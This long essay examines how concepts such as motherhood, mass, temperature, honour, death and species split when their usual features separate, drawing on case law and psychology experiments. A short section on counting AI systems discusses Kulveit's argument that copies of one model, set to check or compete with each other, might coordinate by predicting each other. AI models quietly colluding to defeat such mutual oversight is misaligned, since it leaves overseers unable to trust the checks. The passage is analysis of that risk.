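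In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to apply a 1975 statute to a surrogacy dispute. The statute was meant to give children born outside marriage the same rights as other children, and such disputes were almost unknown when it was written. It let a woman prove that she was the natural mother by showing that she had given birth, and the court held that a blood test would do as well. Johnson had given birth to the child, but blood tests showed that Calvert was the genetic mother. An old Latin maxim, that gestation demonstrates who the mother is, didn't settle the case. It could mean that giving birth made a woman the mother, or that giving birth was perfect evidence of the genetic link that did. Courts had never needed to choose between these readings, because the woman who gave birth had always been the genetic mother.

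The majority used intention to break the tie. When genetics and birth point to different women, the natural mother is "she who intended to procreate the child" and raise it as her own. The judges reasoned that the boy would not have existed if the Calverts had not set out to have him. They added in a footnote that the same rule favours the birth mother in egg donation, where a woman carries a child from a donor's egg to raise it herself.

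The court voted 6–1, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Joyce Kennard, the only woman on the court, dissented. She thought intention was relevant but that the child's best interests should decide. The majority replied that a court has to know who the parents are before it can consider custody. At the hearing, Johnson's lawyer had told the judges that it "tortures the English language" to call a woman who was never pregnant a mother (Los Angeles Times). But English speakers had never had to choose between the woman who gave birth and the genetic mother, so their past usage could not decide the case.

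Another new combination came before a California appeal court in 1998, in the case of Jaycee Buzzanca. Her intended parents had used a donor egg, donor sperm and a surrogate, and had separated before she was born. The trial judge had concluded that she had no legal parents. The appeal court decided that the couple were her parents because they had intended to have her, although neither was biologically related to her.

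The 1993 court had to choose between the women only because it held that California law allowed just one natural mother. The American Civil Liberties Union had urged it to recognise both, and the court refused, partly because doing so would diminish Calvert's role. But in 2005 the same court accepted that both of a child's parents can be women, as CityBeat's *Two Moms Is the Conservative Approach* recounts. Since 2014, California judges have been able to recognise more than two parents if a limit of two would harm the child.

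In Britain, under section 33 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the mother is the woman who carries the child, "and no other woman". According to the Act's official notes, this repeats a 1990 provision, and motherhood can pass to somebody else only through adoption or a *parental order*, which a court makes after the birth. Under this rule, Johnson would have been the boy's mother, and Calvert would have had to ask a court to make her the mother instead.

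The British rule has the advantage that a midwife can see who the mother is. But it makes a surrogate the legal mother of a child she may never have wanted to raise. It also depends on a woman having carried the child, so if doctors ever grow a baby entirely in an artificial womb, section 33 will not identify a mother. Hopster and colleagues suggest that people may then need a new word even for "birth".

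### Which quantity is mass?

In Newton's physics, mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration. It also gives the body's momentum when multiplied by velocity, its total never changes, and every observer measures the same value. Einstein's special relativity (1905) implies that no single quantity does all of this. *Rest mass* is what an observer moving along with the body would measure. *Relativistic mass* is the body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. If m is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

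M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

At the speed of a jet airliner, M and m differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have noticed the difference. At 87% of the speed of light, M is about twice m.

| What Newton's mass did | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the same value for every observer | Yes | No |
| Keeps the same total when particles react | No | Yes |
| Gives momentum when multiplied by velocity | Only approximately, at low speed | Yes |
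| Equals force divided by acceleration | Only approximately, at low speed | Only if the force is at right angles to the motion |

The last row is a problem for both. At 87% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of one kilogram resists a sideways push as if its mass were two kilograms, and a forward push as if it were eight. The physicist Matt Strassler uses this dependence on direction as an argument against relativistic mass, though he swaps the two directions.

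In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. Some of what Newtonians believed about mass is true of rest mass and some is true of relativistic mass, and nothing they did or said favours one over the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that the word "partially referred" to both.

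On Field's account, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "every observer measures the same mass" is true only of rest mass, so neither sentence is true or false. Joining them with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both readings. Everyday claims such as "a parked lorry has more mass than a parked bicycle" are true on both. Field can therefore say that Newtonians knew a great deal about mass without saying which quantity they knew about.

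Thomas Kuhn gave a rival account in a passage that *Meaning Spaces* quotes. He held that Einstein's "mass" refers to something different from Newton's, because "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy". John Earman and Arthur Fine gave another in 1977, replying to Field that Newton's word had referred to rest mass all along. Rest mass also fits a version of the momentum law written in terms of four-dimensional space-time, which supports their case. But Newton could not have had that version in mind, so the old usage seems to support Field's view better.

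Brown (2007), in *On the Concept of Mass in Relativity*, reported that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years and that more physicists now simply called rest mass "mass". He attributed the change to journal articles and the habits of particle physicists. Vesselin Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, called the campaign against relativistic mass "inexplicable and worrisome". He argued that mass is resistance to acceleration, and that since acceleration differs between observers, mass should too. Both sides accept the same equations and predict the same experimental results, so no experiment can decide between them.

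The long argument over relativistic mass counts against Armstrong's suggestion to AXRP that inertial mass had only one real successor.

### Temperature and the feeling of heat

The everyday idea of heat has split into at least three concepts. Armstrong named two of them, the temperature of physics and the sensation of heat. The third, the amount of heat in an object, emerged in the 1760s, when the Scottish chemist Joseph Black showed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. The amount of heat therefore had to be different from the temperature.

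Each of the resulting concepts now has its own science. Chillies contain a chemical that activates the same nerve receptor as scalding water, and menthol activates one that responds to cold, so food can burn or cool the mouth without changing its temperature. Physicists define temperature by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, and they have applied this definition where temperature can't be judged by touch. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound used it to assign a negative temperature to the atomic nuclei in a crystal. The nuclei could hold only a limited amount of energy, so once most of them were in the higher-energy state, adding more energy lowered their entropy, which made the temperature negative. Such a system is hotter than anything at a positive temperature, because heat flows from the system to the other object.

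Nobody had to decide which descendant was the real one. A weather forecast can give 3°C and "feels like −2°C" side by side.

### Honour, gender and equality

Honour divided without any instrument or theory causing it. Armstrong lists "Honour is vital" among the moral principles of the past, and points out that the word has covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity, the right to go first and the duty to take revenge. He thinks most people in an honour culture would still have felt sure it was one thing. For an English gentleman in 1800, it meant keeping his word, paying his gambling debts and fighting anyone who seriously insulted him. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister. Today a prime minister who did that would probably go to prison, however honest he was. Honesty and reputation still matter, but people can discuss each without calling it honour.

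Armstrong's second example is gender in middle-class Victorian England. If a person wore dresses in public, an observer could infer that she couldn't vote, would be expected to run a household and, if married, couldn't own property. He argues that by the 1960s, people in Britain could still roughly define two genders, but could infer much less about a person from their gender. Parliament had extended married women's property rights in 1870 and 1882, and had given women the vote in 1918 and 1928.

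This differs from the red egg at the factory, which the workers did not know how to sort. The reforms made the word "woman" less informative but made hardly anybody harder to classify. Löhr's *Do Socially Disruptive Technologies Really Change Our Concepts or Just Our Conceptions?* describes such cases well. He argues that the disruption comes from changes in the inferences people can draw from one concept to another, whether or not any single concept changes its meaning. Who counts as a woman is a separate dispute. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the word refers to biological sex in the Equality Act 2010, and said it was interpreting the act, not settling the wider public argument.

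These concepts may never have been as unified as Armstrong supposes. Hopster and colleagues warn that talk of disruption can suggest that everyone once shared a single, clear concept, when people may have disagreed about it all along. This objection is serious for honour. The *Iliad* opens with Achilles and Agamemnon quarrelling over the honour due to each of them, and Shakespeare's Falstaff dismisses honour as a mere word. The Victorian cluster also had exceptions, since widows and unmarried women could own property and many working-class women had jobs in mills. But the weaker claim about gender holds up well. Anyone can confirm from the statutes that being a woman predicted a person's legal rights far better in 1850 than in 1960, whereas honour has left no comparable record.

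Armstrong also gave AXRP an example of a moral idea that he thinks people extended successfully. The American Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that "all men are created equal", and he sees a "relatively straight line" from there to votes for women. Campaigners did argue that way, and in 1848 the Seneca Falls convention changed the phrase to "all men and women". But in 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney read the original as excluding Black Americans, arguing that its writers had never meant to include them. His reading was arguably closer to how many of the signatories had behaved, and the line looks straight now largely because the people who wanted the broader reading won.

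### Counting AI systems

The concept of an individual has a similar problem today. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) uses the mountaineer Reinhold Messner as an example. When Messner reached the summit of Everest, nobody asked whether his body, his mind or his motivation had got there, because in humans these go together. Memory and continuity over time normally do too.

In an AI system they can separate. Kulveit considers several things that might count as the individual, including a single conversation, a family of models that its maker keeps updating under one name, and a set of *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which can run a huge number of conversations at once. A developer could probably also recreate a chatbot's character by training a different model on enough examples, and the character would then outlast its weights. Kulveit even considers treating all similar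 AI systems as one loose collective.

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. Someone counting trunks for timber and someone counting genomes will get very different numbers, and both will be right.

An AI's memory is just as easy to detach. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that people can edit, copy or merge the transcripts of conversations with an AI, then continue them with a different model. Such copies already exist for software, while philosophers have only imagined them for humans. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that if a machine made two copies of a person, there might be no answer to which copy was the original, and that this need not matter much.

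How people count AI systems affects some plans for making them safe. Several of these plans have AI systems check or compete with one another, and Kulveit argues that this may fail if the supposed opponents are really parts of one thing. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because the same person plans both hands' moves. Two copies of a model don't have this direct access to each other's plans, but each may be able to predict the other from its own behaviour. Kulveit offers analogies but no experiments, so it is unclear how far this happens in practice.

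Asking AI systems is unlikely to settle what counts as an individual. *Incoherent AI Identities Can Also Be Stable* (2026) describes tests in which models received a self-contradictory identity in their instructions and then rated whether they would like to switch to another. Some preferred to keep it even when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model's stated view of what it is may therefore depend heavily on its instructions.

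Until there is a better answer, it makes sense to count whatever matters for the purpose. An auditor who wants two independent opinions should ask whether they come from different weights, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A user who wants an assistant to remember a project needs the stored conversation. Engineers already say "model", "instance" and "session" when they need to be exact, and those words may replace "individual" in this setting.

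### Four things that can happen to a concept

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto. Either both were planets, probably along with many similar bodies, or neither was. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to require that a planet has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded both.

The other is the ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space, carried light waves and provided a standard of absolute rest. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through it and found none, and in 1905 Einstein called it superfluous. Physicists dropped the word but, as Armstrong stressed to AXRP, kept most of the physics they had built on it.

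| Outcome | Cases | The old word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One main successor | Mass; "created equal" | Stays, with a narrower or wider meaning |
| Several successors | Temperature; perhaps the individual AI system | Stays in loose use beside more exact terms |
| Choice by authority | Motherhood; planet; death in most legal systems | Stays, with an official definition |
| Abandonment | Ether; to a large extent honour | Fades or disappears |

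These categories overlap. Einstein said in 1920 that the space of general relativity could be called an ether, as long as nobody thought of it as moving. If physicists had adopted this usage, the ether would count as a concept with one successor. Gender does not fit neatly into any row, because much of the change was in what people could infer from someone's gender.

The outcome seems to depend more on whether somebody needs a single answer than on how far the features have separated. A registrar has to record a mother when a child is born, and a surgeon must know whether a donor is dead, so legislatures and courts step in. Even the vote on Pluto had an administrative reason. The union used different procedures for naming planets and minor bodies, so it could not name Eris until it knew which Eris was. Nobody faced such a deadline with temperature. This pattern comes from fewer than a dozen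 cases, though, and might not hold in a larger collection.

These cases also don't show how often concepts divide, because this section includes only concepts that did. Many others have survived large changes almost unnoticed. Money has gone from metal to paper to computer entries, and most people never had to ask whether it was still money. Hopster and colleagues call such changes "silent" and give examples such as "digital democracy" and "genetic privacy", in which people have extended an older idea to a new technology. To estimate fairly how often concepts divide, researchers would need to choose concepts in advance, such as a hundred random nouns from an 1850 dictionary, and record what happened to each. Even that would not show how people had used those nouns before anything changed. To learn that, researchers have to give people objects with features that don't usually occur together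 and see how they classify them.

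## How people classify things when the usual features disagree

Psychologists tested whether everyday categories are clusters long before Yudkowsky wrote his factory example. Rosch and Mervis (1975) took the hypothesis of *Family Resemblances* from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had compared the things one word covers to members of a family, who resemble one another in different ways.

Rosch and Mervis picked six categories and 20 members of each. For furniture, these ranged from typical members such as chairs to odd ones such as telephones. Each of 400 students got six of these words, one per category, and had a minute and a half per word to list the thing's attributes. Two judges then removed false attributes and filled in obvious omissions. Four of the categories had a single attribute common to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Even the common attributes often didn't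 distinguish the category, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each item. Each of an item's attributes earned one point for every member of the category that had it, and the item's score was the total. They compared the ranking by score with earlier ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

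| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical | Correlation of score with typicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 | 0.91 |

When the students heard the results, they generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even if they couldn't think of one without exceptions. Rosch and Mervis called this an illusion. People hear "vehicle" and think of cars and buses, which do have a lot in common. Thinking of typical examples may also explain why members of an honour culture felt sure that honour was one thing.

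The study is good evidence that broad categories are clusters of the attributes people can list in 90 seconds, but it can't rule out a common feature that nobody thinks to write down. Narrower categories such as chairs and cars had many more attributes common to every member. A concept can also have typical members and a strict definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447.

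Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978) gives more direct evidence that categories have fuzzy edges. Thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answer in the second session. This suggests that people either have no hidden definition of furniture or apply it inconsistently.

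### Do people notice the correlations?

In 1984 Barbara Malt and Edward Smith showed that the attributes people list for natural categories are correlated within each category. But a formula that included the correlations predicted typicality hardly better than one that only added up single attributes. People responded to correlations mainly when the experimenters drew attention to particular, noticeable pairs.

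Ken McRae got clearer results with tasks that leave less time to reflect. In *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts*, he used lists of properties for 190 concepts and found that correlations between properties affected people's performance in verifying that a thing had a given property. He also measured priming, the effect of one word on the response to a related word that follows it. Shared pairs of correlated properties predicted priming for living things, while shared single properties predicted it for artefacts (things people make).

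So people seem to learn many correlations that they don't use when they judge deliberately. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that someone who thinks using a category could miss a broken correlation, though neither experiment tested what happens when a correlation breaks.

### Raccoons, skunks and tyres

In the 1980s the psychologist Frank Keil told children stories in which an animal's usual features disagreed. JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, describes the best known, in which a raccoon is altered until it is black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. The child then has to say whether it is a raccoon or a skunk. JoVE's scoring scheme gives a child 3 points for answering "raccoon" and 2 for being unable to decide.

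Most of Keil's kindergarten children said the animal was now a skunk. Most of the nine- and ten-year-olds said it was still a raccoon, and the seven-year-olds fell in between. Children of every age accepted that an artefact could change, such as a tyre becoming a shoe. Keil concluded that children come to see an animal's kind as depending on something deeper than its appearance, and an artefact's kind as depending on what people have made it into. Even the youngest children considered more than appearance, since they refused to believe that a porcupine could become a cactus.

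*To Be or Not to Be* (2026), a study of transformations in foods and other things, puts the shift towards internal properties earlier, at around four. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman had asked young children directly about a dog that lost either its blood and bones or its fur. Children of four and five said the dog without insides was no longer a dog. A child can believe insides matter and still be unsure whether surgery has changed an animal's insides, especially when the story includes new glands.

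The difference between animals and artefacts persists in adults. *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, by Hampton and colleagues, tested cases that mixed the features of two categories. People tended to give mixed artefacts more total membership in the two categories than an object could have if it had to be one or the other. They tended to give mixed living things less than that, as if a mixed creature belonged fully to neither kind. In Hopster and colleagues' terms, the first pattern is an overlap and the second is a gap.

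### The bird that turned into an insect

The surgery in Keil's story changed only parts of the raccoon. In 1989 Lance Rips gave adults a story about a deeper change, in which toxic waste causes a bird-like creature to look and act like an insect. The creature still mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), people rated it about 7.1 when asked what it was typical of and about 4.5 when asked what it was likely to be.

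In a second story, bird-like young grow naturally into insect-like adults. People rated the young form as more typical of a bird (3.2) but slightly more likely to be an insect (5.8). If a concept were just a cluster of features and people sorted things by overall resemblance, both ratings should have favored the same category.

Rips also described a round object midway in size between a large coin and a small pizza. People said it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, apparently because quarters are all the same size, while a pizza can be made as small as anyone likes. In 1994 Edward Smith and Steven Sloman found this difference only when they had people think aloud, which suggests that people go by resemblance when they answer quickly and need some reflection to apply the rule about coin size.

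The bird story became one of the standard arguments against treating concepts as clusters, so James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons tested it again in 2007. They wrote 16 similar stories and examined each person's answers as well as the averages. The table shows how many people answered in each way when a story described an accident that changed a creature's appearance and behaviour.

| How they asked | People | New kind | Original kind | No clear pattern |
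| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same people rated typicality and kind | 32 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Separate groups rated typicality and kind | 32 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Choice of kind before and after the change | 46 | 37 | 6 | 3 |
| Same choice, with no mention of offspring | 47 | 46 | 1 | 0 |

Rips's design resembled the first row, where people may have felt they should answer the two questions differently. The experimenters had expected people to resist saying outright that an animal had changed kind, but in the third row 80% said so without much trouble. Of the 110 people who classified creatures in the first three designs, only seven gave the full pattern of answers that Rips had predicted for both accidents and natural growth.

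Hampton and his colleagues also showed how an average can mislead. In the first design, most people consistently classified the creature after the accident as one thing or the other, but they disagreed about which. Their mean rating was 4.8, close to the middle of the scale, which could be mistaken for agreement that the creature was half of each. A designer who trained an AI on that average would give it an opinion that few of them held.

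In their written explanations, ten of the 12 people in the first row appealed at least once to something deeper than appearance, which makes it harder to say that those who chose the new kind were fooled by how the animal looked. One thought that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe without one was more likely to be a camel. On this reasoning, an animal that now behaves differently must have changed inside too. People on the other side relied on the offspring, as in "genetics say it's a walrus". Both groups were looking for a cause but disagreed about which evidence revealed it.

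### The scientist who doesn't care about the truth

For many human roles, people decide who qualifies by considering a purpose as well as visible features. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman introduced the term *dual character concept* for a concept with two tests of membership, one based on concrete features and one on the value those features usually serve. In *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) describe the concrete side of "artist" as artistic skill and the abstract side as aesthetic sensibility and values.

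In one story, George runs experiments and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the correct answers. People leaned towards agreeing both that there is a sense in which George is a scientist and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he isn't truly one. They classified Laura, who fills prescriptions at a pharmacy and cares only about her pay, as a pharmacist without this conflict.

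Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, replicated this result but argued that it doesn't reveal a special type of concept. They wrote new stories for 20 ordinary terms that Knobe, Prasada and Newman had treated as having only one test. In one story, a translator produces a table of contents with the wrong titles, order and page numbers. Across such stories, people on average rated their agreement that the thing was a member of its category at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their agreement that it truly wasn't at 62.

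Phillips and Plunkett also made the effect disappear. In one test, people firmly agreed that a quarrelsome soldier with a poor sense of direction is a soldier. In another, people judged whether Greg, who paints only for money, counts as an artist. Some read that artists were gossiping about him in a café, and others read that tax lawyers were deciding who should handle his accounts. The setting changed their answers, although Greg was the same in both.

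These results are a serious problem for the idea that "scientist" has a structure that "table of contents" lacks. The practical point still holds, and arguably applies more widely, because the results suggest that almost any word can split in this way if a story separates the right features. There is some evidence on the other side. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, points out that French and Spanish mark the difference between the two senses, and argues that the words really do have two related meanings.

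### Tea, salt water and Twin Earth

In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates and found that their beliefs about how much H2O a liquid contains poorly predicted whether they called it water. Water should be an easy case for the theory that people classify by hidden causes, because nearly every adult knows its formula. Yet participants estimated that tea is 91% H2O and salt water 83%, and people call only the second one water. Where a liquid comes from and what people do with it also mattered.

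That is strong evidence about naming but weaker evidence about what people think water is. Someone can call a drink "tea" because that is the useful thing to tell a guest, and still agree that it is mostly water.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst exactly as water does but has a completely different chemical formula. Most philosophers thought it was obvious that this liquid isn't water. When Corcoran asked ordinary people in 2018 about this case and similar ones involving gold and tigers, their answers clustered at both ends of the scale.

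Tobia, Newman and Knobe reused Corcoran's stories in *Water is and is not H2O*. They added a third option, closely modelled on the statements about George, that the liquid is water in one sense but in another sense is not truly water at all. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 391 who passed two comprehension checks.

| Case | Is a member | Is not a member | Both, in different senses |
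| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

The philosophers' answer was a minority view in all three. Appearance clearly mattered, because when another group read about a liquid that had neither the chemistry nor the appearance of water, 81% said flatly that it wasn't water.

The third option may have attracted people who merely thought the case was borderline. A man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, but nobody would conclude that "tall" has two meanings. Tobia and colleagues raise this objection and suggest testing it. When they had 182 other people rate the two halves of the statement separately, agreement was mild, at 4.7 and 4.4 on a scale where 4 is neutral. The result also fits poorly with one of Knobe, Prasada and Newman's comparisons, in which people said that an apparent zebra with donkey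 DNA was not a zebra. Perhaps that case was easier to judge because the DNA was that of another familiar animal, while the Twin Earth liquid has no other name.

Their evidence about context is more convincing. In a further experiment, 456 people were more willing to call a Twin Earth substance water, gold or a tiger under a town regulation, such as one on home pools, than under a university's rule about materials for a science exam. Another story described fish whose genes a laboratory had altered to make them grow all year. People were more willing to call them salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. Responses to the salmon story did not differ between 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

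### From stories to real words

Most of these participants were American students or people who answer surveys online, so the percentages could well differ elsewhere. The stories are also artificial in a way that matters for splintering, because nobody has to live with the answer, and nobody can argue about it or ask an expert.

In 2004 Laura Siminoff and colleagues reported how 1,351 Ohio residents classified three patients. About 86% said that a brain-dead patient was dead, in line with the law. But 57% said the same of a patient in a coma, and 34% of a patient in a vegetative state, both of whom are legally alive. Only about a third believed that someone who is brain dead is legally dead. More than twenty years after the presidential commission recommended a legal definition of death, respondents still disagreed about who was dead, and they generally counted more people as dead than doctors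 and legislators did.

Even a perfect survey of what people now think a word means may poorly predict what it will come to mean. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the state charged for inspecting fish oil. Samuel Mitchill, a leading naturalist, testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. The jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, which probably matched how most New Yorkers talked. Mitchill's view is now common knowledge, even among children.

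The tomato went the other way. In 1893 the US Supreme Court accepted that it is botanically a fruit but ruled that it was a vegetable for import duty, partly because people eat it with dinner and not as dessert. Cooks still call it a vegetable, though botanists don't, and Rosch and Mervis put it on both their fruit and vegetable lists. In both disputes people knew about the hidden biology and the everyday use, but not which of the two later speakers would care about more.

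## Are concepts clusters or definitions?

Experiments can show how people sort things, but people sometimes sort things wrongly. The New Yorkers who called a whale a fish in 1818 were arguably mistaken, and anyone who thinks so must believe that something besides their habits determines what "fish" applies to. Philosophers disagree about what that could be, and their disagreement bears on the claim by Franklin and colleagues that, outside mathematics, "all human concepts refer to collections of correlated features". If a concept is only a collection of features, it is at risk whenever they separate, but it may survive if something underlying the features determines what it applies to.

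### The search for definitions

The oldest view, the *classical theory*, is that concepts have definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes such a definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, every square is a flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles, and every figure that meets these conditions is a square. Without the condition about angles, the definition would also cover every rhombus.

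A concept like this doesn't splinter when other features change. If every square anyone had seen was blue and someone then saw a red one, nobody would have to rethink the word "square". Bernat, Culver and Gert were looking for a definition of death that would be equally stable.

The main problem with the classical theory is that "few successful definitions have ever been provided" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Many philosophers used to think that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which somebody has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In a similar example from Bertrand Russell, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. He has a true belief and a good reason for it, but he doesn't really know the time. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the definition but have not agreed on any.

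Even "bachelor", the textbook example of a word with a definition, has awkward cases. A man who has lived with the same partner for thirty years and has three children with her is an unmarried man, but few people would introduce him as a bachelor. The definition caused less trouble when most couples who lived together were married. Its defenders can fairly reply that he is a bachelor and that the word is only misleading in his case, but then a listener can no longer learn from the word what they probably wanted to know.

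In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked readers to look for a feature common to all games. Chess has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall doesn't. Tennis takes skill, but some card games take only luck. He found no common feature, only overlapping similarities, which he called *family resemblances*. He compared them to the overlapping fibres that make a thread strong even if no single fibre runs its whole length.

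Failing to find a common feature doesn't prove there isn't one, though. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits offered a definition of "game", the word Wittgenstein had chosen. His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, want the ball in the hole but agree not to carry it there. The definition fits golf and chess well, but it doesn't fit ring-a-ring o' roses, so anyone who accepts it has to say that this isn't a game.

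### Gaps that nobody has noticed

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts about the physical world have gaps, which he called *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. One is an animal that seems to be an ordinary cat until it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Another is a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Past use of the words "cat" and "gold" doesn't determine whether they apply in these cases.

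He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. No similar agreement would close all the gaps in "gold", because nobody can list them in advance.

Simon Blackburn uses the word "mother" to illustrate open texture in his *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy* (1994). He calls it fruitless to ask whether the real mother is the woman who supplied the egg, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it. A year earlier, the California judges in *Johnson v. Calvert* had to answer that question.

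*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from what people can find out. If an animal might be a clever fake, people are missing a fact about it, which is not indeterminacy. There is indeterminacy if the animal is certainly not a fake but has risen from the dead, because people may then know everything about it and still not know what to call it.

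Waismann's argument also gives an engineer little help in predicting which concepts are likely to fail. Nearly every empirical word has open texture, including "cat", even though no cat has ever grown to a gigantic size. To predict failures, the engineer needs to know what currently keeps each concept's features together.

### Laws, points in space and causes

Putnam took a step in that direction in 1962. He contrasted "bachelor", which has a single criterion, with *law-cluster* concepts such as energy, which get their identity from the many scientific laws they appear in. Before 1905, physicists took kinetic energy to be ½mv², where m is a body's mass and v its speed, and this looked like a definition. Relativity replaced it with

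E = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two formulas agree almost perfectly. At 87% of the speed of light, the old one gives only about three-eighths of the correct value. Physicists concluded that they had been slightly wrong about kinetic energy, not that they had started to talk about something else. Energy still turned into heat, and its total was still constant, so there was plenty left to identify it by.

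On Putnam's account, a concept can lose any one of its laws as long as most of the others remain. But the remaining laws may not all describe the same thing, as Field argued about mass.

Yudkowsky pictures concepts more geometrically, in a space with one dimension for every feature, where each object is a point. Robins and sparrows lie close together, penguins are further out, and large empty regions separate birds from everything else. A word points to a clump of points, and on this view a definition only has to direct people to the right clump. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes then plucked a chicken and brought it to Plato's school. Plato's definition had worked because there were no other featherless bipeds nearby before Diogenes plucked the chicken.

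The cluster picture doesn't specify how to measure distance. Whether a whale is nearer to a cow or a tuna depends on how much weight fins get compared with lungs. Armstrong makes a similar point about categories in general, observing that nationality is far more useful than eye colour for understanding history, while the reverse is true in genetics.

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) argued that many scientific concepts are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism makes them do so. He called these *homeostatic property clusters*, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Biological species are his main example. Tigers resemble one another in build, physiology and behaviour partly because they interbreed and so keep exchanging genes. Both the mechanism and the shared properties help define the species.

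Someone who knows the mechanism that makes features correlate can also work out what would stop them from correlating. Yudkowsky's factory worker knows that blue eggs usually contain vanadium but not why, and so can't predict when a blue egg won't. A doctor knows that the bacteria in tuberculosis cause the cough, the fever and the weight loss, and so can predict that a strong cough medicine may stop only the cough, while an antibiotic that kills the bacteria should in time remove most of the symptoms. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) defends this view of diseases in general, with the underlying disease process as the mechanism.

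Death is an even better example. Once Bichat had described how the heart, lungs and brain depend on one another, anyone could infer that a machine replacing one of them might produce some signs of death without the others. In about 1810 the London surgeon Benjamin Brodie tested this on animals. He cut off their heads, tied the blood vessels, pumped air into the lungs and found that the hearts kept beating. That was nearly 150 years before Mollaret and Goulon described patients whose hearts kept beating without a working brain.

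Boyd accepted that knowing the mechanism doesn't tell us how to classify the new case. When some of the properties are missing or part of the mechanism has stopped, he wrote, there may be no right answer about whether something belongs to the kind. He thought it would be a mistake to impose a precise boundary. One species becomes two through populations that are partly separate, so drawing a sharp line between them would hide how evolution works.

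The philosopher of science Ian Hacking (1991) welcomed Boyd's clusters but refused to extend them to kinds of people. He thought that people, unlike tigers, change in response to how others classify them. Boyd replied that classification has effects like any other cause, and that this doesn't make a social kind less real. Hacking's point matters more for predicting splintering than Boyd allowed. In Victorian Britain, wearing dresses was tied to having no vote by an act of Parliament, which lasted until enough people objected to it. A change like that is much harder to forecast than what an antibiotic will do.

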